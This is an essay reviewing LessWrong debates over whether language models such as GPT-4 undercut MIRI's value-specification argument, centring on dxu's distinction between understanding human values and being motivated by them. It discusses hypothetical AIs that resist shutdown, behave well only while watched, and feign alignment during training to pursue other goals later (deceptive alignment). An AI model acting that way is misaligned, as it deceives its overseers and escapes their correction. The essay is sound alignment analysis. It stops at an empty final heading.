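# dxu's replies to Matthew Barnett on whether language models undercut MIRI's value specification argument

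## What Barnett argued, and what MIRI had said before

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI, so that others can design such systems to serve human interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky is its best-known writer. Nate Soares was its executive director in 2017, and Rob Bensinger worked with both. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, that the language model GPT-4 had shown one part of designing such systems to be easier than these three had said. Yudkowsky and others replied that a system can understand human values without being motivated by them. Much of the wider dispute was about what MIRI had originally claimed.

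GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI then trained it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Since people cannot rate every answer, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would, and training reinforces the answers that score highly.

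Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people want. Here, a system understands human values if it can predict or state correctly what people would judge good or bad. It is motivated by those values if it chooses actions because they serve those values, even when nobody is checking. Value specification, which Barnett also calls value identification, is the separate task of producing an explicit, usable function that scores how good any outcome is by human standards. A function that assigns a number to each outcome in this way is called a utility function. Researchers later drew a related distinction between outer alignment, which means giving training an objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Value specification falls roughly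 under outer alignment.

### The burning building and the broom

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome the user asked for occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by setting a different reset probability for each. With a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, a fair coin ends up tails 99 times in 100.

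The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph for its scanners to identify her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which quickly takes her away from the centre and so lowers the reset probability.

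Yudkowsky then has the user patch the wish by forbidding explosions, and the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one way for the wish to go wrong but leaves countless others, because the wish omits many things the user wanted: that she live, that she not be burnt, that the rescue not traumatise her, and that the family dog survive too if possible. Yudkowsky granted that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but he thought it would be long. He concluded that a safe wish must include a whole human morality, and that the only safe genie is one that already judges outcomes as the wisher does.

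In a 2017 talk at Google, transcribed in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares drew a similar lesson from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares wrote the broom's orders as a program. The program's objective function gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the broom searches the available actions for one with a high expected score.

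The first problem is that the function omits much of what Mickey cares about. Soares suggested adding −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and many more terms. The second is that a program maximising an expected score has no reason to stop. If the broom puts the probability of a full cauldron at 99.9% and has resources to spare, adding another bucket may still raise that probability slightly. A capable enough broom would also resist Mickey's attempts to switch it off, since it couldn't fill the cauldron while suspended.

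Soares stressed that the broom never rebels against Mickey's code. The pump doesn't disobey anyone either. Barnett built his case on the problem in both stories, which is that the machine pursues exactly the objective it received and the objective is wrong.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) starts from an exchange he had seen several times. Critics told MIRI that Yudkowsky's genies lacked common sense, that GPT-4 has it, and that MIRI should therefore change its mind. MIRI's people replied that they had never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Barnett agreed with MIRI about this, but objected that the exchange skipped value specification, which MIRI had also treated as hard.

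Value specification is easily confused with understanding values, and several of Barnett's readers confused the two. An AI might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or stay silent. Someone who has solved value specification has a function to consult, and could in principle give it to a machine that maximises whatever function it receives.

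Barnett argued that GPT-4 is on the way to supplying such a function. It generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, tends to do what users mean rather than what they literally ask for, and does both in answers that people can read. He thought developers could soon ask a successor that handles images as well as text whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its replies as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement. He was ready to bet against people who doubted that AI would get there soon. He concluded that, of the two hard problems MIRI had named, specifying the function and getting an AI to care about maximising it, the first had turned out to be easier than MIRI had portrayed it.

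Barnett cited Yudkowsky's own wording against the possible objection that ordinary human judgement was never going to be good enough. In the burning-building essay, Yudkowsky had written of all the judgements "you would make", which seems to mean the judgements of one ordinary person. Yudkowsky also had a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. Barnett took CEV to be an aspiration for a world in which people have solved every part of alignment, not the minimum for avoiding extinction.

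Barnett's conclusion was narrower than many readers supposed. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to fail at understanding human values, and he later put that disclaimer at the top of the post. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or think that anyone had solved alignment. In the comments, he called inner alignment the part that seemed hard and said he had deliberately avoided arguing that alignment is easy.

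Barnett had made a version of the argument earlier in 2023, in a shorter comment. The comment relied mainly on GPT-4's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones and to put the answer in writing. The full post added the claim that GPT-4 also carries out the instructions people intend. One objector to the comment said that MIRI had always had stranger cases in mind, such as what sort of utopia an AI would choose to build. Barnett called this moving the goalposts. He replied that very few humans could say how to build a utopia either, and that an AI that followed common-sense morality would not rush into anything irreversible before consulting people.

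Barnett endorsed a summary by the commenter Linch. Linch argued that in 2000 or 2010 people should have been very unsure how complicated human values are. A fairly simple mathematical statement might capture them, or specifying them might require simulating many people deliberating with one another, where one small mistake ruins the whole thing. If values turn out to be nearer the simple end, alignment should look easier, though still unsolved. Barnett added the caveat that he was making no claim about how much damage a small error in the values might do. An AI with every human value except an objection to murder could still be a catastrophe. He later stopped emphasizing simplicity and said it mattered more that developers now had an explicit representation of human values that they could easily use in training.

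### Did MIRI call specification hard?

MIRI's researchers had treated value specification as a problem in more than one publication. In a research agenda co-written with Yudkowsky, Taylor (2016) named specifying the right kind of objective function as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment. Soares and Fallenstein devoted a section of the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* to value specification. Barnett quoted a 2017 agenda in which MIRI's researchers judged it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks.

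But the same passage also contains MIRI's later defence, that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal need not pursue it. The researchers gave the example of humans, who can learn what natural selection "intended" sex for and still use contraceptives. The 2017 agenda makes clear that MIRI worried about more than specification.

Barnett also relied on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment for which Yudkowsky wrote. One page defines value identification as pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent, and lists the complexity of value as a central difficulty. Someone on MIRI's side replied that this page is a three-sentence stub, and that "pinpointing" might just as well mean pinpointing in the agent's goals as in its beliefs. That is a fair point about that page, but another Arbital page is harder to dismiss. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete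 physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and adds that having one would probably solve the whole problem. This looks like what Barnett was talking about, except that the function must capture value "in all its glory", and he was offering value as an average person sees it. He acknowledged this difference. His best evidence came in 2024, when he quoted a third Arbital page, on why building a nice AI should be hard. It says the reason is that "niceness requires a lot of work to specify", and the author expressly sets aside the idea that AIs have a natural urge to be nasty.

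Soares and Barnett disagreed over Soares's own paper on value learning. Barnett had quoted its warning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares replied by pointing to the abstract, where he had written that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He took this as a sign that he remembered correctly and had never meant that understanding was the difficulty. The published abstract does contain that sentence, but the one before it concerns programmed goals that fall short of what the programmers intended. The earlier abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is closer to Barnett's reading. It states that such a machine does what its program dictates, and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Soares appears to have had both worries. When Barnett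 repeated that he had never accused him of thinking AI would not understand people, Soares apologised for making him repeat himself and said he still only partly saw the point.

Barnett's case is weaker on how hard MIRI thought it would be to specify values by different methods. MIRI's researchers called it hopeless to write values down by hand. In the 2017 agenda, they compared the task to recognising cats. No one can program a rule that picks out cats in pictures, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and perhaps a system could learn values in the same way. Soares drew the same comparison in his talk. GPT-4 learned from data, so it succeeded by a method that MIRI had thought might work. Still, Soares did not think this method would be easy. According to MIRI's transcript, he thought most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values and making sure that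 the part of the system that searches for actions is correctly connected to the result. A note to the transcript anticipates language models by warning that a system may learn a great deal about human language and concepts without any of that changing its objective.

A commenter who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on MIRI's main write-ups of the cauldron example said it was meant to expose a gap in the theory of rational agents, and was never a forecast about buckets. Filling a bucket sounds trivial, but nobody could write down a simple formal description of an optimising process that predictably fills one without major side effects. The commenter wrote that it would not have occurred to MIRI to treat a neural network filling a real bucket as a test. Another commenter, dsj, disagreed, arguing that MIRI had been claiming that nobody knew how to get a generally intelligent machine to do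 mundane tasks safely, and that GPT-4 was roughly such a machine. Bensinger conceded in the same discussion that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. The theoretical reading fits most of the talk, which covers many candidate formulas and how they fail. It fits less well with Soares's remark that the flooding broom is "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

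People defending MIRI most often cite the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care", from an essay by Bensinger. Barnett concluded from a close reading of the essay that the genie cares too much about the utility function its programmers wrote and doesn't care what they meant by it. His reading seems right. Much of Bensinger's argument is that programmers must write the first, weaker version of an AI before a superintelligence exists to tell them what to write, and that their mistakes persist however well the later system understands people.

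If that was the worry, a system that can report human values while it is still too weak to be dangerous is an important development. One reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that in 2007 people on LessWrong believed a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form but would also kill everyone, and that by 2023 a language model could do the job approximately without killing anyone. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well this early. MIRI's defenders replied that a wrong forecast about language does not make language a major part of the alignment problem. That is true, but AI's early skill with language does affect which tools people will have when they attempt the rest of the problem.

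### The 2024 note and Barnett's second look

Yudkowsky's first reply, in 2023, largely argued against a claim that Barnett had said he was not making. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling what people would approve of, and that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Barnett answered by quoting the paragraphs in which he had said that MIRI never held the view Yudkowsky was denying.

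In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He said that its example was not about an AI, and that its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest full description of them. This mattered to a larger argument because it affects how much one has to get an AI to want. A commenter disputed the claim that the example was not about an AI, noting that Yudkowsky had linked to the essay from another one of the same period while describing people who make wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI". In that sense the example was about AI. The rest of the note is consistent with the essay.

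Barnett was unsure whether the note was meant for him, but he replied and explained why complexity should matter. If human values are complicated, he argued, it is hard to make an AI care about them. But if people have a transparent function that reliably scores any state of the world, the AI need only care about that function, and a pointer to the function is simple however complicated its contents are. Yudkowsky allowed that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches. He thought they would still be too hard, because nobody knows how to get an AI to point at anything, and the evaluator would not reduce what has to end up inside the AI. He also objected to Barnett's use of "outer alignment" for an essay written years before anyone coined the term. Barnett said he was using it only as a label for a problem that the essay clearly portrays. He did not object to the parable itself, only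 to how people had used it to argue that alignment is hard. By then the two disagreed not only about history but also about whether a usable function outside the AI makes the job inside it any smaller.

About a year after publishing the post, Barnett wrote that he had not changed his mind about its content, but he agreed with Seth Herd, another LessWrong user, that it was "important but not well executed". He said that he had been careless with his language, that readers had misread him in a predictable direction, and that answering within MIRI's own framing had been a mistake. In his restatement, he no longer presented GPT-4 as a value function. As he remembered it, a common belief on LessWrong around 2015 was that developers would give an AI a specific goal, often imagined as a utility function in code, and that the goal would be subtly wrong, so the AI would cause a disaster by following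 it rigidly. He wrote that current language models do not usually fail in this way and mostly do what their users mean.

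## dxu's distinction between understanding values and being motivated by them

MIRI's defenders told Barnett that understanding values is different from being motivated by them. dxu, a LessWrong user who often defends MIRI-style arguments, drew the same distinction in several related debates. Surviving copies of the discussion under Barnett's post show no comments under dxu's name, but they omit many commenters' names. In *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, dxu attributes some of the claims to "my Eliezer model", meaning dxu's understanding of Yudkowsky's views, and does not necessarily endorse them.

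### A judge and a planner

The burning building example illustrates the distinction. Suppose that two programs replace the Outcome Pump. The first, a judge, scores any outcome just as the wisher would. The second, a planner, ranks the available plans by how far they would move the mother from the centre of the building, which is the goal the wisher mistakenly gave the pump. It then carries out the top-ranked plan.

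| Plan | Judge's score | Distance in metres (the planner's goal) |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her down the stairs | 100 | 30 |
| She climbs out of a low window and breaks an ankle | 40 | 10 |
| The gas main explodes and throws her body clear | −100 | 120 |

The judge is right all three times, but the planner chooses the explosion because 120 is the largest number in the column it uses. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, and neither would letting the planner read the judge's scores, because those scores play no part in the ranking. The planner could even report truthfully that the wisher will be horrified and still choose the explosion.

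Suppose the planner learned its goal from examples that included only the firefighter and the window. Ranking those two plans by distance gives the same order as human judgement, so the planner would choose the firefighter every time, and an observer might conclude that it cared about the mother. Or suppose the planner does care about distance but loses 200 points for any plan that someone present would object to. While the wisher is watching, the explosion scores −80 and the firefighter scores 30, so the planner chooses the firefighter. Once the wisher leaves, the explosion scores 120 again and the planner chooses it.

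dxu raised a related problem with Thomas Kwa about a mathematical model that writes a proxy goal U as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. dxu objected that this makes it sound as if some true value survives everywhere inside the proxy, when a real mistake in the goal could wash it out entirely. The table gives a small example. Subtracting the judge's score from the distance leaves errors of −70, −30 and 220, so the error is largest where the outcome is worst, and V and X are far from independent.

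Kwa agreed that independence was probably the model's biggest weakness, but thought that a goal trained to approximate V would match it because of real features of the data, not by coincidence. Kwa expected the errors to come from parts of V that appear only outside the training data, or from parts of U that reward tricking the overseer. The planner that had no explosions in its training makes the first kind of error, and the one that behaves well only while the wisher is watching comes close to the second.

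### Does a good answerer want anything?

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, dxu discussed whether a system's competence at planning reveals anything about what it wants. The comment opens with lines written by someone else, whom ryan_greenblatt identifies in a reply as "Paul". Paul's point is that a system may be good at saying which action would maximize the expected amount of X without wanting X, in the sense of behaving like something that pursues X. One way to check is to ask the system about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at working out which actions have which consequences.

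dxu added a pointer to a comment by "Nate", presumably Soares, and called it reasonably persuasive. It argues that answering and wanting go together precisely when reaching the outcome means working through a lot of complexity in the environment. A rescue is a reasonable illustration. Anyone could write out in advance the steps for leading someone down an empty stairwell. In a real fire the stairs may collapse or the mother may hide, and whatever gets her out has to keep adjusting its actions towards the same result.

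Elsewhere dxu described a "goal representation" in similar terms, as what a system ends up with when it is easier to describe the final state compactly than to give an equivalent set of constraints on every route to it. For example, "The mother is outside and unhurt" is much shorter than instructions covering every possible fire.

Greenblatt didn't see why one couldn't ask, at each moment, which action would now maximize X, since asking repeatedly seemed to have much the same properties as asking once. This is a good reply, though the whole arrangement may still want X. If a program carries out each answer and then asks again, the arrangement steers towards X and so wants it in the behavioural sense. But people wrote X into the question, so they can still read the goal and change it, as long as the system giving the answers has no goal of its own.

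The commenter simon argued with dxu about that last condition. dxu used chess as an example, saying that a system that reliably names the best move must be doing some kind of search internally. simon agreed but attributed the search to the "mask", the character a language model is playing at the moment, which wants to play chess because the prompt calls for it. simon argued that a separate goal behind the mask would be extra machinery that training didn't reward. dxu rejected the premise that the training task has "any direct influence" on how an inner optimizer thinks. Taken literally, that seems too strong, because training shapes all the machinery that does the thinking. dxu needs only the weaker claim that training can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same outputs.

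simon later found it extremely plausible that a model contains general machinery which builds a temporary character and then reads the answer off it. simon still denied that this machinery must have aims or abilities of its own apart from the character. As far as the exchange goes, I can't see that either of them had evidence to settle the point.

 

Even so, dxu's comments are consistent. A system can know what is good without wanting anything, but a system skilled at getting difficult things done tends to want something, though not necessarily what is good.

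dxu also argued that simple goals about outcomes have an advantage over goals that encode rules of conduct. One can restate a rule such as "never lie" as a goal over whole histories of the universe, but dxu put the length of that description at around 2^(10^80) bits. An objector replied that description length depends on the language one chooses. dxu answered that a translator of fixed length turns any program in one language into a program in the other, so two languages can disagree about a goal's length by at most the length of the translator. No physical system could use a language whose translator was astronomically long.

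That rules out only the most extreme disagreements. In the usual mathematical treatment, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a translator a few hundred bits long could reverse the ranking of "far from the building" and "safely rescued". A system can also follow a short rule directly, without first turning it into a goal about the universe.

### When nobody is there to approve

dxu came closest to the planner that waits for the wisher to leave in an exchange with Ebenezer Dukakis. They were discussing an instruction to optimize a company in a way that people would accept after a great deal of deliberation. dxu thought the trouble would start once the system acted where no human was available to oversee it, since "accepting" would then refer only to what people would have said. After deployment, dxu added, nobody will be present for everything the system does.

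Dukakis thought someone could always be present but doubted this was necessary. Developers routinely choose models by how well they fit data collected in the past, and a person's presence makes no difference to that. Dukakis also asked whether dxu was simply saying that the system might fail to generalize and, if so, whether progress on generalization would make alignment easier.

The answer ought to be yes on this version of the worry. The planner that had seen only the firefighter and the window failed because it generalized wrongly from them. But a more capable planner won't necessarily do better, because it can get much better at predicting explosions and still rank plans by distance.

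Dukakis's other argument concerned an AI that models the world in terms of quantum fields. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book, the AI would have to read the philosopher's opinions out of its simulation, and training would give it a lot of practice at this. That is a good reason to expect an accurate judge, but it is little evidence of what the planner will use to rank plans.

On the Alignment Forum, dxu was replying to a commenter who argued that penalizing bad actions selects against bad motives even if nobody inspects the motives. The commenter accepted that this might produce a model that behaves until it is certain it won't be caught, but thought a model with good motives was also plausible, and more likely as people get better at noticing bad actions. Rohin Shah replied to dxu that he could not see why people treated it as nearly certain that AI would exploit the gap between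 a proxy and the real aim, and that everyone would die as a result.

Shah suggested comparing the kinds of model that training might produce. One wants to help people but flatters them because flattery earns reward. Another has an unrelated goal and behaves well until it can take over. A third has a mixture of motives and mostly repeats strategies that have worked before. Shah expected this third kind to be the norm until AI was well past human level. All three could earn similar rewards, while an ideally helpful model might earn less because it wouldn't play to its raters' biases. Shah's list is a useful corrective to the table above, whose planner has a single, perfectly consistent goal. dxu also has doubts about mixed motives, and expects that when mixed drives settle into a coherent set of values, most of the original drives will be left out.

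### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A model that learns by copying people might pick up their motives along with their knowledge. The commenter jacob_cannell argued that language models and human brains learn from basically the same data, with similar training objectives, and so come to work in similar ways. dxu replied that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would also learn from the same data, yet would represent the world very differently from a human.

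In response, jacob_cannell clearly stated the distinction dxu was defending. AIXI is a theoretical agent that combines a predictor with a reward function. Two AIXI agents could have the same model of the world but different rewards, and might end up killing each other. A shared understanding of the world is therefore not enough for alignment, and jacob_cannell said he would never argue that it was. But human writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a model trained on it can take on human values to some degree, and developers can influence the result by choosing the data.

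dxu was willing to entertain this but expected it to come at a price. In a discussion with the commenter tailcalled, dxu wrote that if imitation does pass on safety, imitators probably won't reach powerful new capabilities without some further step that doesn't consist of copying weaker human agents. The two were discussing a language model trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer without a separate reward model. tailcalled imagined such systems hiring large numbers of people to learn new tasks that the systems could then copy, which would transform society without any leap beyond human ability. They might still do terrible things on request, but tailcalled saw that as a matter for policy, as it is with people. tailcalled nevertheless expected something else to replace these systems, and thought the replacement could threaten humanity's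 survival.

dxu saw a later kind of training as the missing step. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. dxu wrote that this shift "basically obviates" safety arguments that relied on imitation as a key source of good behaviour, because training now also pushes models towards correct answers. It can reinforce a line of reasoning that gets a problem right even if no person would have reasoned that way.

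The direction of the argument seems right, but "obviates" is too strong. Reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and rewarding that model for correct mathematics doesn't by itself show what happens to any motives it learned from the writing. GPT-4 wasn't a pure imitator either, since OpenAI had trained it on human ratings. The newer training weakens an argument like jacob_cannell's, which needs imitation to supply the motives, but it weakens Barnett's original argument much less, because that argument needs only a model whose moral judgements people can consult.

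### How much of this answers Barnett

The distinction is a good answer to someone who thinks GPT-4's sensible moral views show that it has good motives. But Barnett had already accepted the distinction and was arguing about the judge, the middle column of the table. If a planner ranks plans badly, that isn't evidence that the judge is missing or that it was easy to build.

The distinction also matters less for the machines in MIRI's old stories than for trained ones. The Outcome Pump has no motives beyond its settings. If the wisher could set it to follow the judge's score instead of distance, it would choose the firefighter, and the only difficulty would have been getting the judge. Barnett's point is strongest against this older picture, in which programmers write the goal. dxu's concern is strongest when the goal has to come from training. Developers can reward a network for choosing plans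 that the judge scores highly, but the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to agree with those scores, as the planner trained on two examples shows.

Barnett also relied on how well GPT-4 behaves when people give it instructions. dxu's distinction has more force here, because a planner with the wrong goal can behave well as long as its options are familiar or someone is watching. Good behaviour is still evidence, since many planners with bad goals would have failed by now, but its strength depends on how varied the situations have been.

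dxu once wrote that if alignment turned out to happen by default, people would have no way of finding out except by being careless and getting lucky. Yet dxu was also enthusiastic about a proposed test that might do better, which would identify a system's hidden goals from how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. For the planner, that would mean offering it the explosion in a simulation. dxu thought the method ought to work if the inputs were varied enough, and asked for reasons it might fail. One reply was that researchers would first need a system that definitely pursues goals of its own and is still too weak to be dangerous, and that this could be a difficult target to hit.

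## Why training might teach values without instilling them

dxu's distinction doesn't explain why understanding and motivation should come apart. Developers train one network on one body of data, and a network that learns what people approve of might also learn to aim for it. Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett contains the beginnings of an explanation, and Bensinger and other commenters developed it or attacked it.

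### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky compared better prediction of human judgements to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need bearings if it were possible, and engineers can improve them, but better bearings are no reason to be more hopeful about perpetual motion. The comparison overstates his argument, since physics rules out perpetual motion and he offered no similar proof about preferences. He claimed that progress on prediction is progress on the easier part of the problem.

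The complexity of human values makes instilling them, already the harder part, even more difficult. Yudkowsky argued that developers have only shaky methods for putting anything into an AI's preferences, and that a shaky method is more likely to fail on something large than on a single bit of information.

Suppose a method gets each piece of a goal right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would get a goal with 100 pieces entirely right about 37% of the time, and a goal with 1,000 pieces about once in 23,000 attempts. But these figures depend heavily on the pieces being independent. If the AI already has a single concept that covers all 1,000 pieces, and training attaches its motivation to that concept, the pieces succeed or fail together.

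One commenter asked why acquiring a target should be any harder than finding it, when a model will find it on request. The commenter reasoned that if a model could find human values and still not adopt them, it must consider them inferior to some other set. Another commenter, TAG, asked whether this assumed that the model already had values of its own. Bensinger replied that an agent normally ranks its own preferences above anyone else's, and doesn't need superior moral insight to do so. He wrote that he likes vanilla ice cream but doesn't infer that every advanced alien species will come to like it.

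### Does reality "bite back"?

Bensinger's main answer was that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about astrophysics and economics too, so training on almost any hard task helps correct the fault. But an AI that cares less about human welfare may predict the movements of stars just as well as one that cares more.

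Bensinger gave the example of teaching an AI about the state of the economy. Developers would give the AI good reasoning habits and some basic knowledge and let it work out the rest, rather than hand it a long list of facts to recite. There is no such shortcut for making an AI want the economy to be in some complicated state, because reasoning well doesn't supply the missing parts of a goal. Bensinger therefore called the complexity of value a multiplier on the difficulty of instilling the right preferences.

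The commenter 1a3orn replied that this depends on what developers choose to train for. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, and developers decide what counts towards it. If half the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct raises the loss as much as factual error does. 1a3orn also guessed that Bensinger would say this works for the fairly simple systems of 2023 but fails once an AI solves problems far from anything in its training, or reasons in ways that people can't give feedback on.

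Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to be good at Atari games and to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI might instead end up wanting to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, while believing that making diamonds will serve this goal, perhaps because it has worked out that its programmers want diamonds. It would make as many diamonds as an AI that really wants them, so nothing in training would select against it. Bensinger added that an AI with half the skills it needs tends to want the rest, while an AI that has come to like carbon atoms is under no extra pressure to like diamonds in particular. Training also can't penalize an AI for destroying the world, because no one would survive to apply the penalty.

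1a3orn was still unconvinced, arguing that as a learner improves, its remaining mistakes become more specific and so does the correction. If a model has learned not to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, training will penalise that mistake. Similarly, a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly. 1a3orn also argued that models acquire "wants" only from the behaviour that training reinforces, and that developers can make that training as sensitive to human morality as they like.

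1a3orn seems to be right about the carbon atoms. An AI that makes graphite when the task calls for diamond gets a worse score, and training corrects this as long as the examples include both. The AI that wants digits of pi avoids this correction because it never makes the graphite. But to behave this way, it first needs a goal that extends beyond the current task, some knowledge of what its trainers reward, and a reason to expect that cooperating now will help it later. Ordinary training can correct a network without these. Much therefore depends on whether a network acquires decent motives before it can reason about its own training, and neither 1a3orn nor dxu offered evidence about which comes first.

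Thoth Hermes objected to Bensinger that other agents are part of reality. They may destroy or modify an agent whose preferences threaten them, so bad preferences can harm the agent that holds them. This is true of a weak agent whose preferences are visible. But the same pressure also favours agents that hide their preferences, and it weakens as an agent becomes stronger than those who would punish it.

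### How many bits a goal needs

Another commenter set aside the question of who had said what and restated Yudkowsky's point about complexity. On this account, the relevant measure is how complex a goal is given everything the model already knows about the world. The comment concerns mesa-optimizers, trained models that search for ways to achieve some objective. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper was about what happens when training produces such a model. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to have the intended objective.

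A network that predicts human moral writing already contains much of the long description needed to specify human values. The part that sets the network's goal therefore needs only a reference to that description, much like the pointer Barnett later described to Yudkowsky. dxu accepted that human values become easier to point to as models improve, but said this doesn't help because everything else becomes easier to point to as well.

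To put the argument mathematically, suppose training favours simple goals, so that a goal that takes K bits to pick out, given the model's knowledge, has a weight of 2^(−K). If two goals fit the training data equally well, the odds between them depend only on the difference in bits. The numbers below are invented.

| State of the model's knowledge | Human values | Rival goal | Odds in favour of the rival |
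|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 bits | 50 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| Better model, each reference 20 bits shorter | 40 bits | 30 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| Better model, each reference half as long | 30 bits | 25 bits | 32 to 1 |

In the second row, human values have become much easier to point to, but training is no more likely to select them. The third row is more hopeful, because halving both numbers also halves the gap between them. dxu said only that the relative difficulty doesn't necessarily change, which allows either case.

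Rival goals can outweigh human values without being simpler, if there are enough of them. Suppose a million long-term goals each take 60 bits to specify, the same as human values. A model with any of these goals might reason that it should behave well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. All million goals would then fit the training data, and together they would outweigh human values by a million to one. The commenter considered this the key argument for expecting deceptive alignment.

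It's hard to know how much weight to put on this, because no one in the discussion had measured how many bits a goal takes up in a real network. The answer also depends on the language used to count them, as it does in dxu's argument about rules of conduct. The commenter also allowed for path dependence, where the solution a network ends up with can depend on what it learned earlier as well as on which solution is simplest. A language model has absorbed a great deal of human moral writing before anyone starts rating its answers. If the ratings mostly strengthen whatever already produces the good answers, the million unrelated goals may never become candidates, though they may if training searches more widely.

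The success of language models changed the commenter's view in one respect, by suggesting that predicting text might be a fairly simple goal. Prediction seems much easier to point to than human values. A model with that goal wouldn't be motivated by human values, but it might also lack the long-term aim that makes deception worthwhile. The commenter was unsure whether prediction is simpler than a deceptive goal.

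A model also can't refer to things it hasn't learned about. One pessimistic commenter didn't want a model's picture of human moral talk to govern a superintelligence at all, and would rather instil "corrigibility", roughly a willingness to accept correction, along with a preference for low-impact actions. The commenter thought these were missing from the training data because humans don't have such values. Someone replied that humans do write about them, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. The reply is right that a model can learn these concepts from the data, but here too, reading about a servant who always accepts correction can teach a model what corrigibility is without making the model corrigible.

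### How would anyone know?

The argument so far assumes that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, asked Yudkowsky why anyone should believe this. People often dismiss work on current models by saying it doesn't make the AI really care about anything, and Turner asked what they had observed about a model's internal motives that would be less likely if they were wrong.

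Turner objected to confident statements that GPT-4 is "only predicting what comes next". He thought it quite possible that GPT-4 has motives like a human's, though he didn't claim that it does. GPT-4 did begin by learning to predict text, but that describes its training, and a network trained to predict may do so through something that deserves to be called choosing. If so, when developers change how a model behaves, for instance by making it flatter users less, that is evidence that they can influence its motives.

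Max H, another LessWrong user, answered that calling GPT-4 a predictor is a reminder of what it literally does. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and programmers decide how to use those probabilities. He meant this description to leave open why a model assigns the probabilities it does. He would readily accept that a complete simulation of a human brain had preferences. Before attributing preferences to anything else, he would probably require roughly human-level ability, including the ability to act on its own. He thought that systems built by running a language model repeatedly might be getting close.

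He was also sceptical that a single pass through the network has room for a motivational system. Suppose a user asks for the recipe for a dangerous chemical, and the model will begin its reply with either "Sorry" or "Here". That first word largely settles whether it refuses, so whatever makes the decision has to fit into one pass. It also has to leave enough of the network free to understand the question and write either answer, since a model that would normally refuse can still produce the recipe when a user tricks it. A person faced with the same request might wonder who is asking, consider what is at stake, feel uneasy, draft an answer and think again before giving it. Max H thought anything small enough to fit into one pass was too simple to be called a motivational system, at least compared with a human's.

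That was a reasonable objection to GPT-4 as it worked in 2023. It applies less well to models like o1, whose written reasoning lets them evaluate and re-evaluate a request over many passes. The size of the mechanism may also matter less than he suggests. A thermostat controls the temperature without a motivational system, and a small mechanism that reliably selects "Sorry" or "Here" controls whether the user gets the recipe.

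Turner broadly agreed with Max H's reply. He imagined a looser similarity to humans, in which different circumstances activate different influences on behaviour, probably in the network's later layers. He noted some evidence against this picture. He would have expected the most sophisticated steering to happen late, but studies of what a network would predict if it stopped at each layer suggest that it refines its answer throughout.

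In principle, researchers can settle such questions by looking inside the network. Noosphere89 argued that neural networks are "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number in them. Someone replied that people call networks black boxes because they don't understand how those numbers produce the answers. Both points are correct, but access is still useful because researchers who can't yet identify a network's motives by inspecting it can alter part of it and see which behaviour changes.

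### Caring, but not robustly

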